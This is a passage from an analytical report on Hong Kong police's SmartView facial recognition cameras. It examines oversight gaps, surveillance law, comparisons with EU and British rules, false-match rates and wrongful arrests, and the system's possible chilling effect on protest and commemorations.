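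### The face-scanning gates at Laguna City

The PCPD has spoken publicly about another facial recognition system, the gates at Laguna City. It asked the management company for information to check compliance with the Privacy Ordinance, explaining that "facial images constitute sensitive personal data", according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City*. On 16 November, the day police activated facial recognition in SmartView, the company promised to cooperate.

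The office acted before the gates came into use, which a district councillor expected in January. It was particularly concerned with data security. In its public statements, the company does not explain how long it will keep residents' facial data or whether they can continue to use door cards. A check does not mean the company has broken the law. If a later investigation found that it had, the Commissioner could order it to remedy the breach, and disobeying would be an offence.

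The PCPD's earlier guidance on biometric data, revised in 2020, is relevant to both systems. It recommends converting facial images into numbers as soon as possible, then safely discarding the originals. It also recommends offering an alternative where practicable, such as a smartcard instead of a fingerprint scan at work. If the police's 180-day data includes photographs of faces, as ID Tech reported, the police are keeping images that the guidance encourages organisations to delete early, although officers may need some of them to check matches.

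A resident of Laguna City can ask for a door card instead, and the guidance supports that request. Police cannot offer pedestrians a similar choice, because a system that let people opt out would be useless for finding suspects. SmartView therefore has to be justified by necessity rather than consent, which makes clear limits on retention more important.

The privacy regulator treated the two systems differently, but this does not prove that it was lenient with the police. It opened the Laguna City check on its own initiative, whereas officers say they consulted it beforehand about SmartView, and it may have asked the police the same questions in private. However, Laguna City residents know that the regulator is asking about their data, while people who pass SmartView cameras have only an officer's word that it raised no objection.

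## Police power and independent oversight

Eric Lai's comment to AFP in October 2025, before the activation, was a short argument about police power. As the Jamaica Observer carried it, the argument has four parts:

1. Independent watchdogs have not overseen Hong Kong's police effectively.
2. The city has no clear rules on how law enforcement agencies may use AI.
3. It is therefore questionable whether existing law can stop police from abusing AI surveillance.
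4. It is also questionable whether the authorities buy the technology with "proper regard for human rights due diligence", that is, after checking what harm a product or its supplier might do to people's rights.

Lai accused nobody of misusing the cameras, and the argument holds even if every officer so far has behaved well. But it depends on both the rules being vague and the watchdog being weak, because either a strong watchdog or clear legal rules, which judges would enforce, could restrain the police.

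Neither AFP's report on the activation nor Zhao's, two days later, quoted Lai or any other lawyer.

### What the complaints council can do

The Hong Kong police investigate complaints against their own officers through an internal unit, the Complaints Against Police Office, which gathers the evidence and reaches a finding. The Independent Police Complaints Council, a statutory body since 2009, then reviews the unit's work. Its observers can attend interviews, and its members can question witnesses, ask the unit to reinvestigate, and report their disagreement to the Chief Executive, who heads the city's government.

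The council cannot investigate complaints itself, compel witnesses to testify or discipline officers. The Chief Executive appoints all its members, though former police officers may not serve. In 2019 the council invited a panel of overseas policing experts to help it study that year's protests. The experts found a "crucial shortfall" in the council's powers and investigative capacity, and withdrew in December.

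The council generally deals with complaints from people directly affected by police conduct, or from someone acting for them. This is a further obstacle to complaints about facial recognition, because a man whose photograph an officer runs through a month of street footage will probably never find out, unlike a man hit by an officer, who can complain the same day.

The council does have the power to identify faults in police procedures that might lead to complaints, and to recommend changes, so it could examine the approval rules for SmartView before anyone complains. In the statement Zhao reported, the police listed their safeguards without mentioning the council.

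Other bodies have narrower roles. The Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration across most of the government, can investigate the police only for breaking the government's code on access to information. The Independent Commission Against Corruption is separate from the police and could pursue an officer who sold search results. Prosecutors could charge an officer with misconduct in public office for a serious abuse. Lai's first premise, that oversight of the police was not effective, seems right for a search that nobody paid for and whose target never learns of it. It would be too strong if he had said that no outsider could act against the police.

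### A surveillance law that stops at the street

Hong Kong already has stronger oversight for some kinds of police surveillance. Under the Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance of 2006, officers need approval before they tap a telephone or watch someone covertly. A judge from a special panel approves the more intrusive operations, and a police officer ranked senior superintendent or above can approve the others. A separate commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge, checks whether officers obeyed the law and reports each year how many applications were granted and refused. People who suspect that officers have watched them unlawfully can ask the commissioner to investigate and may receive compensation.

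SmartView almost certainly falls outside that law. The ordinance covers covert surveillance only where the target is entitled to a reasonable expectation of privacy, and under its terms nobody has that entitlement for what they do in a public place, except for words they speak, write or read there. It also applies only when officers try to keep the target unaware of the surveillance, and the police could point to the notices beside their cameras.

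Police therefore need a judge's approval to hide a microphone in a suspect's flat, but only an inspector's to trace the same suspect's movements across the city for a month. The exclusion for public places made more sense in 2006, when watching a person in the street meant sending someone to do it. Lawmakers could narrow it by requiring authorisation whenever police search for a particular face across many cameras, wherever they are.

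That change might not cover national security cases. Rules made under the 2020 national security law let the Chief Executive, instead of a judge, approve the more intrusive covert surveillance in those cases. The Chief Executive also chairs the committee that supervises this surveillance.

The history of the 2006 ordinance gives some support to Lai, because a court had found that rules the executive wrote for itself were not enough. Police had previously carried out covert surveillance under an order that the Chief Executive issued in 2005. In February 2006 the Court of First Instance held that the order did not amount to the "legal procedures" that the Basic Law, the city's constitution, requires before officials may inspect private communications. The government then had to take a bill to the legislature. The ruling concerned communications, not movements in the street, so it would not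 decide a case about SmartView.

### Rules on AI and the choice of supplier

When Lai spoke, Hong Kong had guidance on AI but no statute on police use of it. The government's Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework called for departments to assess their AI projects, and the Privacy Commissioner had published advice on AI and personal data. Neither was written specifically for the police, and a resident could not sue an officer for ignoring either.

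According to RTHK, Joe Chow said in February 2026 that the launch depended partly on the legal framework, which suggests that some legal work remained. Police have not publicly explained what the legal issues were or how they resolved them, and their statement after the activation cited no law specifically on facial recognition.

Lai's second premise needs updating because some rules have existed since November 2026. For example, an inspector must approve each use. But the police can rewrite their own rules without asking the legislature. The Hong Kong Police Force says a "comprehensive and robust internal guideline" governs the camera system, but people outside the force know the guideline only from what officers have told reporters. Publishing it would inform the public and could also allow courts to hold the police to it, because courts in common-law systems such as Hong Kong's can hold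 a public body to a published policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it.

There is less evidence on procurement. According to the Legislative Council paper of February 2026, the police plan to hire a supplier directly rather than hold an open tender. The paper cites security and the need for the new equipment to work with the first phase. These are plausible reasons for a police surveillance system. However, an open tender usually produces a public specification and losing bidders with a motive to complain, which direct hiring does not.

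The paper does not mention a human rights check on the supplier or its software. Its budget includes HK$90.9 million, with no breakdown, for a group of costs that covers testing, security audits and a privacy impact assessment. It allocates about HK$1.2 million over six years to training officers to operate the system, or 0.03% of the HK$4.07 billion total, though the force may fund other training from its ordinary budget. The police may have vetted the supplier thoroughly in private without recording it in a funding paper. Lai's doubt about due diligence is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the checks were missing.

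### The safeguards the police describe

The police respond to concerns about abuse by citing internal controls, most of which appear in the statement to Zhao. The anoni.net community found another in Sing Tao Headline and The Standard's reports on the 5 November briefing. It requires that, before officers retrieve footage, the use of SmartView be necessary and the cameras and hours requested fit the purpose of the investigation.

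| Safeguard | Who applies or checks it | What the police have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Only a small number of trained officers have access | The police | How many officers, and what the training covers |
| A supervisor approves each use | An officer ranked inspector or above | How many requests supervisors receive and refuse |
| Two tests before officers retrieve footage | The police | The written tests, and how often requests fail them |
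| Logs of every operation, reviewed for compliance | The police have named no outside reviewer | The results of the reviews |
| A privacy impact assessment | A consultancy hired by the police | The assessment |

These controls are sensible. The two tests resemble the question the PCPD asks of anyone installing a camera, whether there are "any less privacy-intrusive alternatives". An officer who must explain why ordinary police work is not enough is less likely to search out of curiosity. Logs can also deter misuse, because officers know that the system records every search and that an improper one could end their career.

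An officer who wants to find a former partner who has moved away could enter the partner's photograph under the number of a real robbery case and ask to search cameras near the scene. If the inspector saw an ordinary request and approved it, the log would show an approved search. To discover the abuse, a reviewer would have to open the robbery file and notice that the person in the photograph has nothing to do with the case. The chance of discovery depends on how many searches reviewers check against case files and whether they work for the same commander as the officer. The police have not disclosed either detail.

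星島日報 reports that Chow said the system follows a principle of checks and balances. In the arrangements described so far, one police officer checks another. This can work well against a rogue constable, but it is much less useful if a senior officer wants the search or the whole force takes a broad view of what is necessary.

The consultancy is the only outside body in the table, and its role may be limited. The force's SmartView page describes an assessment for "installing CCTVs in public places" and does not mention facial recognition. Police told reporters in November that they had based their operating procedures on an independent assessment and on discussions with the Privacy Commissioner's office. That assessment could be the same one or a newer one that covers facial recognition.

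The police have good reasons to keep some decisions and information inside the force. A search for a confused elderly person cannot wait until a court opens, and details of a current investigation could warn a suspect. Neither reason applies to publishing yearly totals of requests, refusals and breaches. The commissioner for covert surveillance has published such figures on telephone tapping for years.

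### What a wrongly searched person could do

In theory, someone the police searched for without good reason has several remedies. They could complain to the Privacy Commissioner or to the police, in which case the complaints council would review the result. They could also claim compensation under the Privacy Ordinance, including for hurt feelings, if the police broke its requirements and caused damage. Or they could ask the High Court to review whether the search was lawful.

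All four depend on the person finding out about the search. The police have not announced any duty to tell people after a search, even when the investigation is over and telling them could do no harm. Someone charged with a crime may learn of a search from the evidence in court, but someone the police search for and then rule out may hear nothing. That person would have to guess that a search had happened, then ask for data that the police may be entitled to withhold. An independent inspector with access to the logs would reduce this problem, because the inspector could find a bad search without a complaint from its target.

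### The European Union's ban on live identification

The EU's ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public is in Article 5 of its Artificial Intelligence Act and has applied since February 2025. It covers what SmartView does in a live alert, and allows police to do it only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
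- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law permitting the practice. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection authority of each use, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output.

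Hong Kong's example of a live alert, a missing elderly person at high risk, would meet the EU's purpose test, and the urgent procedure would let officers start looking immediately. An alert for a wanted pickpocket would fail the test because the EU list does not include ordinary theft. Hong Kong police have said they will use the function to investigate crimes but have not announced a minimum level of seriousness. Like the EU, they require a person to assess the match before acting.

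The Act, including its ban, does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security. SmartView would not qualify for that exemption because police also use it against burglars, but a European security service's own system might.

The Act is more permissive about retrospective searches. Police looking for a suspect or convicted person in recorded footage must request approval from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, and must link the search to a specific crime. They do not need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence. These duties are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

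### Why South Wales Police lost in court

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after cameras on a police van probably scanned his face twice, when he was in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The software compared passers-by with a watch list. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the software unlawful for three reasons.

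The first was that the rules did not settle whom the police could put on a watch list or where they could use the cameras. The judges wrote that "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers". One watch list category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could have meant almost anyone. An interference with private life must have a basis in law that is clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, and the judges found that these rules did not meet that standard.

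The force had also wrongly assumed in its data protection assessment that scanning did not interfere with the right of passers-by to a private life. It had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret.

Bridges won only part of his case. The judges rejected his argument that police use of facial recognition was disproportionate on the two occasions he complained of. They also did not ban police from using the technology, so South Wales Police could resume once they had better rules.

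SmartView raises the same two questions of who can be searched for and where. Officers may search for a face to investigate a crime, which could include the face of a witness or a suspect's friend unless the internal guideline is narrower than the announcement. They may search any connected camera that fits the purpose of the investigation. The officer and the approving inspector make both choices. South Wales Police lost its case even though it had a published policy and was covered by a statutory code of practice on surveillance cameras.

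The Hong Kong police could reply that their system is more restrained in one way than that of South Wales Police, who scanned whole crowds for hundreds of people at a time. In Hong Kong, an inspector must approve every use and connect it to a case. This requirement would help the Hong Kong police in court on the question of who can be searched for, though less if the guideline stays unpublished, since people need to be able to find out the rules.

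### British rules since the case

Britain responded with national guidance rather than a dedicated law. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, told forces to set criteria for their live facial recognition watch lists and for choosing locations. A superintendent normally authorises a deployment, and an inspector may do so only in an urgent case. London's Metropolitan Police also publish a record of each deployment, including the number of alerts. The legal basis is still a mixture of common law police powers and data protection, human rights and equality law.

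In December 2025 Britain's Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technology. No Act of Parliament then dealt specifically with police use of it, so Hong Kong's police are not unusual in using facial recognition without a special law. British forces differ from Hong Kong's more in what they publish and in how many outsiders can challenge them.

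Bridges and the EU's ban both concern live use, so they are most relevant to SmartView's live alerts. The foreign comparison is less exact for retrospective searches, which police may well use more often. British officers mostly use retrospective facial recognition to identify someone by comparing a picture from a crime with photographs of people they have previously arrested. With SmartView, police can search for the face of someone they have already identified and find where that person has been.

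## Wrong matches and the evidence of benefit

AFP's dispatch of October 2025 mentioned worries about false matches but named nobody who held them, and in the Jamaica Observer's copy they follow a sentence about Britain's use of the technology. Cara Candelario has since raised the concern about SmartView itself, writing in CaraComp's *Hong Kong Police Force Facial Recognition* (2026) on 8 November 2026, eight days before the activation, that in a network this large "even small error rates add up to real people". Three days after the activation, Candelario asked in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) how anyone would challenge a mistaken match.

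As a software seller, CaraComp gains when people worry about careless matching, but its warning rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

### How many alerts would be right

The false match rate here is the share of people the software flags among those the police are not looking for. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the software miss more wanted people.

Suppose a million people walk past cameras running a live alert, and police want 10 of them. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. These figures are invented for illustration.

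- Right alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Wrong alerts: 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are right: 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

The software is correct about 99.99% of the people who pass, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are wrong because police are looking for so few of the million people. If they were looking for 1,000 instead, about 900 alerts would be right and 100 wrong.

The chance of a false match also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the watch list, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. If the error rate for a single comparison is 1 in 10 million, a list of 1,000 faces raises it to about 1 in 10,000 for each passer-by. Searching for one missing person would therefore produce far fewer false matches than searching for every wanted person in the city.

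Hong Kong police have published neither a false match rate nor a missed match rate for SmartView, so nobody outside the force can replace the invented figures with real ones.

A narrow retrospective search gives different numbers. Suppose a robber is believed to have run past four cameras that filmed 5,000 other people in the same hour. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce half a false match on average, and about two in three matches would be right if the robber was there. Searching a month of footage containing 50 million appearances would produce about 5,000 false matches at the same threshold.

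Those errors would also cluster, because the software may flag a man who resembles the robber every time he walks to work past the same camera. Twenty matches along one route could therefore be the same mistake repeated, even though they look like strong confirmation.

### What tests have measured

The best facial recognition software rarely fails when the photographs are good. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the most accurate program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. But most of those photographs were posed, while street cameras film people who are moving and looking elsewhere.

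Tests on passing crowds are more relevant to live alerts. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023. At the recommended threshold, the software detected 89% of the people on the watch list. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the list held 10,000 faces, and 1 in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

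Police have reported lower false alert rates in real use. A trial in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine false alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). The Metropolitan Police counted 10 among more than 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. The table applies each rate to the earlier example, in which 10 people in a million are wanted and the system detects 90% of them.

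| Source of the false match rate | Rate | Wrong alerts per million people | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| British laboratory, 10,000 faces on the list | 1 in 6,000 | 167 | 5% |
| British laboratory, 1,000 faces on the list | 1 in 60,000 | 17 | 35% |
| Western Australian trial | 1 in 153,000 | 7 | 58% |
| Metropolitan Police | 1 in 315,000 | 3 | 74% |

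The Metropolitan Police did better than the last row suggests. Only 10 of their 2,077 alerts were wrong, because hundreds of people on their watch lists walked past for every million faces scanned. The 8% figure is therefore pessimistic for a well-run system in a well-chosen place. But London's police have mostly used vans parked at spots they chose, while many SmartView cameras point down from lampposts. Field results also leave out missed matches, since nobody can count the wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

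British tests of retrospective searches gave more worrying results. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's findings on the software that searches the national police database. At a low threshold, searches for people not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce this bias, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads.

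Those percentages do not apply to Hong Kong, where most people are ethnically Chinese and the software may be different. In 2019 NIST found that many programs made 10 to 100 times more false matches among East Asian and African faces than among Eastern European ones, though some programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces. SmartView might therefore work well for most residents and worse for the city's South Asian minority, but without a test on local faces this is a guess.

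### What an officer's check can catch

The police replied in their statement to Zhao that officers check every flagged face and look for other evidence. That would remove many mistakes, because an officer can see at once that a flagged passer-by is thirty years too young, or discover that the person was at work across the harbour.

Comparing the two faces more carefully is less reliable than it sounds, because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect. David White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with software that screens passport applications. People looking for the right adult face in the software's list of candidates made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specialist facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. The Hong Kong police say their operators are trained, but how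 much that helps depends greatly on whether they took a short course or had years of practice.

Seeking other evidence can also fail to correct a wrong match. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and had only watched the video. The contractor chose Williams, but this added almost no evidence because the software had already selected him for looking like the man in the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up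 that directly follows one.

The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine such wrongful arrests in the United States, according to CaraComp. That is few compared with the number of searches American police run, but the count includes only cases that came to light. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida officers who treated possible matches as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated further. Careful checking is harder to sustain when police run many searches. *Facial Recognition Systems* (CaraComp, 2026) reports that New York police ran about 26,000 searches with gaps in oversight.

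Useful evidence has to come from something other than the person's face, such as a phone's location or the stolen goods. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) recommends that police find out where the person was, look for anything else that links them to the scene, ask a second trained person to compare the faces, and record all of this. The Hong Kong statement does not specify which methods officers must use, or whether a second person checks the match.

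Live alerts leave officers less time for any of this. They have minutes before the person disappears into a station, so their first real check may be to stop that person. In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station after a false match. Human review prevented an arrest, but only after officers had stopped him. Thompson said they kept him for almost half an hour and demanded fingerprints, although he had shown them identification.

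### Crimes solved without facial recognition

The police justify the cameras by citing their results. SmartView had helped solve 2,192 cases and led to 2,831 arrests by 31 October 2026, according to police figures that the newspaper Wen Wei Po reported the day before the activation. AFP's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) gave rounded versions of both numbers on the day of the activation. It correctly attributed the results to the cameras, but a reader of an article about facial recognition could easily attribute them to the new software.

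Almost none of those cases can have involved facial recognition. Guancha reported that police were still testing the function in October, when they announced that the total had passed 2,000. The final figure includes the month of the trial, so a handful may have involved it.

The earlier figures do provide a baseline. The total was 1,659 cases on 30 June, according to 星島日報, so SmartView helped solve 533 more in the next four months, or about 133 a month. If the monthly figure rises in 2027, some of the increase will come from the thousands of cameras the police are adding. To isolate the benefit of facial recognition, the police would have to compare similar cases with and without it.

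Even the baseline may overstate the cameras' benefit, because police might have solved some of those cases without the footage. The number is also modest compared with the about 95,000 crimes Hong Kong recorded in 2024 alone, although nearly half of those were frauds, which street cameras seldom help solve. But the SmartView cases include murders, robberies and woundings, and solving a few more of those may benefit the public greatly.

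星島日報 reported that Joe Chow also credited the system with a large rise in the detection rate and with the city having no robberies in September. Facial recognition was not in regular use that month. The cameras may have deterred some robbers, but one month without robberies is too little evidence to separate their effect from that of ordinary policing or chance.

### The trial and the first weeks

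The best evidence for facial recognition itself comes from the October trial. Police entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who had left a care home, and found them within an hour and a half of the report, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. The person had dementia, Metro HK reported. Police also said testing had led to a suspect's arrest, but Metro HK's summary does not name the crime.

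The rescue shows that the function can work on Hong Kong's streets, and false matches do the least harm when police are searching for missing people. An officer who approaches the wrong elderly person can apologise and move on, whereas a confused person could die if found an hour late. But one success does not show how many searches failed, how many wrong people the system flagged, or how soon officers would have found the person by other means.

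Police can make quick arrests without facial recognition. On 15 June 2026, two men posing as customers attacked the owner of a hair salon in Sai Wan and took a gold necklace worth HK$12,000. Officers went through a large amount of footage, including SmartView's, and traced the men to a gold shop where they had sold the necklace. They arrested both within six hours, according to 香港文匯網's *（有片）西環髮廊店主遇劫 「銳眼」助攻警6小時閃電拘兩賊* (2026). An equally fast arrest with facial recognition would therefore not prove that the software sped it up. The software might still spare officers much of the viewing, and police could measure the hours of work saved per case.

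Little evidence has emerged in the few weeks since the activation, which is too short a time to expect much. On 21 November 星島日報's *警方以「銳眼」系統偵破13宗套假牌案 47歲男涉危險駕駛被捕* (2026) reported the arrest of a 47-year-old man whom police had used SmartView to find. He was suspected in at least 13 cases of driving with false number plates. SmartView could already read number plates in 2025, so the arrest is not evidence that facial recognition helps.

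### Secrecy and outside testing

Police chief Chow has refused to disclose the system's technical details or the limits of its capabilities. Wen Wei Po reported that when he was asked about masks, he replied that police could arrest criminals whatever disguise they used. But police also have fingerprints, witnesses and informers, so his reply does not show whether the software can identify a masked face.

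Publishing which disguises defeat SmartView, or which cameras are running live alerts at a given time, would help burglars more than the public. But the general effect of masks is already public knowledge. In tests that NIST published in 2020, even the best programs then available failed to match about 5% of masked faces, and many did much worse, though developers have since improved them.

Knowing the overall error rate would do little to help a burglar evade the system, because even if he knew that it misses one wanted person in ten, he couldn't tell whether it would miss him. London's police publish their false alerts and let an outside laboratory test their software, and they still make arrests with it.

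Hong Kong's police could give a laboratory confidential access to SmartView and publish only the results. The laboratory would need to test the system with its own cameras, by day and at night, on volunteers of different ages and ethnic groups, and measure both false and missed matches at the thresholds officers use. Each year, the police could then publish how many alerts the system produced, how many were wrong and how many people officers stopped because of them.

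## Deterrence of protest

False matches harm the people whom officers stop. Surveillance can also affect people whom no officer ever approaches, because some will skip a lawful march if they fear that police could identify and punish them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Applied to SmartView, the argument has four steps:

1. Cameras with facial recognition can show police who was at a gathering.
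2. Going to a gathering may bring punishment.
3. People know this.
4. Some of them therefore stay away, even from lawful gatherings.

No named critic appears to have argued that the November 2026 activation would deter protest. A security vendor's blog post from before the activation came closest, but it attributed the worry to unnamed groups. In 2024 Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, told CNN that the 2,000 cameras police were then installing could be "used for political repression" under the national security law, Biometric Update reported. Tsang was discussing an earlier plan, and how the authorities might use cameras rather than whether people would avoid protests. Eric Lai's criticism of the 2025 plan, as AFP reported it, concerned oversight of the police. The Human Rights Foundation mentioned protesters, but it was writing about drones.

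### From a face in a crowd to a name

Police say officers start with a photograph and look for that face on camera. Identifying a stranger on camera would instead require a collection of photographs labelled with names, such as the one the Immigration Department keeps for identity cards. Police have not announced any link between SmartView and such a collection.

An officer could use SmartView to identify a protester by taking a face from footage of a gathering, searching other cameras for it and following the person to the entrance of a housing estate, where a guard might supply the name. Officers could also start with a photograph of a known activist and check whether that person attended the gathering. Police described the functions used in both searches on 5 November, though an inspector would have to approve the searches as part of a criminal investigation.

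SmartView's software also monitors crowds, a use that CNA listed first in its summary on the day of the activation. Detecting a dangerous crush does not require identifying anyone, but people in a crowd cannot tell which function the camera above them is running, so they decide whether to attend based on what they believe it is doing.

### Masks and lampposts in 2019

Hong Kong protesters tried to evade facial recognition years before police had it on street cameras. During the 2019 protests, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China, many marchers wore masks and some pointed lasers at cameras. On 24 August that year, protesters in Kowloon cut down a "smart" lamppost, a new type fitted with sensors and cameras, because they believed it could recognise faces. The government replied that the lampposts collected information such as traffic and weather data and had no facial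 recognition function. Seven years later, Zhao lists smart lampposts among the places where police have mounted SmartView cameras.

In October 2019 the government used emergency powers to ban face coverings at public gatherings, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a HK$25,000 fine. The ban covered both lawful and unlawful marches, though people with a reasonable excuse, such as a medical need, had a defence. The Court of First Instance found it unconstitutional that November. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored the ban at unlawful and unauthorised assemblies, and in December the Court of Final Appeal upheld it at lawful gatherings too. The judges gave weight to the fact that peaceful gatherings had turned violent and that masks had let lawbreakers act with impunity.

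Under that ruling, marchers probably cannot cover their faces merely to avoid cameras. But the judges, ruling almost six years before the activation, assessed the ban as a response to petrol bombs and wrecked railway stations. They did not consider whether it would be justified in a calm city where police could search for any uncovered face, and a court might decide that question differently.

Facial recognition could in principle have made the policing of the 2019 protests fairer. By April 2025, police had arrested 10,279 people over the protests, of whom 2,976 had been prosecuted and 2,422 convicted, according to Human Rights Watch's *China building a patriots only Hong Kong* (2025). About seven in ten of those arrested had not been prosecuted. Officers have less reason to round up everyone in the street if software helps them find the person who threw a petrol bomb. But that will reassure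 peaceful marchers only if they trust the police to leave them alone.

### Flowers outside Prince Edward station

Arrests in September 2026 gave people a reason to doubt it. The arrests followed a commemoration of the police operation inside Prince Edward station on 31 August 2019. In *Remembering ‘831’ when police stormed Hong Kong’s metro system*, the campaigner Rogers accuses officers of attacking passengers. Some protesters came to believe that people had died, which the authorities deny.

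Early commemorations drew crowds. At one, Claudia Mo, then a pro-democracy lawmaker, collected flowers outside the station. People queued for two hours and filled at least 15 boxes while police searched those dressed in black, according to The Standard's *Littering nuisance penalties for remembering Prince Edward station raid*.

On the evening of 31 August 2026, some people stood outside the station holding flowers and, according to police, shouted seditious slogans. National security officers made the first arrests three days later, as Hong Kong's Information Services Department (2026) announced in *國安處拘兩男一女*. They had arrested eight people by 30 September, according to the department's notice of that date.

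| Date of arrest | People arrested | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Two men and a woman | 33 to 79 |
| 27–28 September 2026 | A man and two women | 46 to 65 |
| 30 September 2026 | A man and a woman | 37 and 58 |

Police suspected all eight of acting with seditious intention. They accused the first three of using lies to stir up hatred of the government and the police, and said the "831 incident", as mourners call it, had no basis in fact. The 2024 security ordinance raised the maximum sentence for a first conviction from two years in prison to seven, according to CIVICUS (2026), an international alliance of civil society groups.

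Local media identified the man arrested on 30 September as Tang Ho-wing, founder of the online outlet Boom News, according to Kanis Leung (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest journalist from online news outlet over alleged sedition*. The Hong Kong Journalists Association said this was the first publicly known time police had used the 2024 law's sedition offence against a journalist. Police did not specify what Tang had done, but anonymous sources in the local press connected the arrest to a live broadcast on 31 August.

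Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Silences Remembrance of Police Abuses*, a dispatch of 2 October 2026, describes laying flowers, speaking out and reporting the news as "once ordinary acts" that can now lead to prison. The dispatch criticised the national security laws and was published six weeks before the activation. The eight had been arrested, not convicted, and the police allegation concerned slogans and false claims as well as flowers. Someone who stood there in silence might have been safe, but a person deciding whether to go next year cannot be sure of that.

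Police have not explained how they identified the eight people, but they presumably did so without facial recognition, which they had not yet activated. The last two arrests came 30 days after the gathering, about when SmartView deletes ordinary footage. If facial recognition had been running that evening and had stored the faces of passers-by, police could have kept that data until 27 February 2027.

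### Candles for Tiananmen

Police have also acted against people who mark 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Tens of thousands used to gather in Victoria Park for the anniversary. In 2022 police warned that they could treat even someone alone and away from the park as part of an illegal assembly, which carries a sentence of up to five years, according to Global Voices' *Tiananmen massacre vigils are banned in Hong Kong* (2022). The next year they detained 32 people for holding candles and flowers, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Hong Kong’s crackdown intensifies*.

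Grundy, Hutton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tiananmen crackdown commemorations foiled by large Hong Kong police deployment* that hundreds of officers stood around the park and the nearby shopping streets in 2024. Police detained a performance artist who appeared to write "8964", the date of the massacre, in the air. A year later, plainclothes officers stopped and searched another artist the day before the anniversary, according to the campaign group Hong Kong Watch.

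On 21 August 2026 a court convicted Chow Hang-tung and Lee Cheuk-yan, who had led the group behind the Tiananmen vigils, of inciting subversion. *Hong Kong activists convicted for Tiananmen vigils* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that they face up to 10 years in prison. Elaine Pearson, the organisation's Asia director, said the verdict showed that "public displays of mourning have become a crime". Her claim goes further than the verdict, which concerned two organisers and a specific offence, but people who once attended the vigils could easily draw the same conclusion.

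Around the park, police relied on officers at the scene. Facial recognition could let them watch streets in a similar way when no officer is present, at little extra cost.

### Whether a national security offence is a crime

In their statement to Zhao, the police listed national security and public order among SmartView's aims. But they have promised to use facial recognition only in cases involving crimes or high-risk missing people. These statements are compatible, because the network can have aims that facial recognition is not used for.

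However, the narrower promise does not exclude national security cases, because sedition and subversion are crimes. Under the announced wording, officers could search for everyone who held flowers at Prince Edward once they suspected those people of acting with seditious intention.

The Public Order Ordinance requires organisers to notify police a week before a march of more than 30 people or a meeting of more than 50. Knowingly joining an unauthorised assembly is punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the assembly is peaceful. Police would therefore not need a national security offence to act against protesters.

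If police keep the promise, they cannot search footage of a lawful rally merely to list everyone who attended. But if one person threw a bottle, police would have a crime to investigate, which might justify searching footage of the whole crowd.

Police could promise not to use facial recognition for offences that consist only of speech or peaceful attendance, or ask a judge to approve those searches, but they have announced neither limit. Excluding all national security cases would be a poor solution because they include terrorism.

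### A lone protester in Moscow

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who had been prosecuted for protesting. In August 2019 he had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

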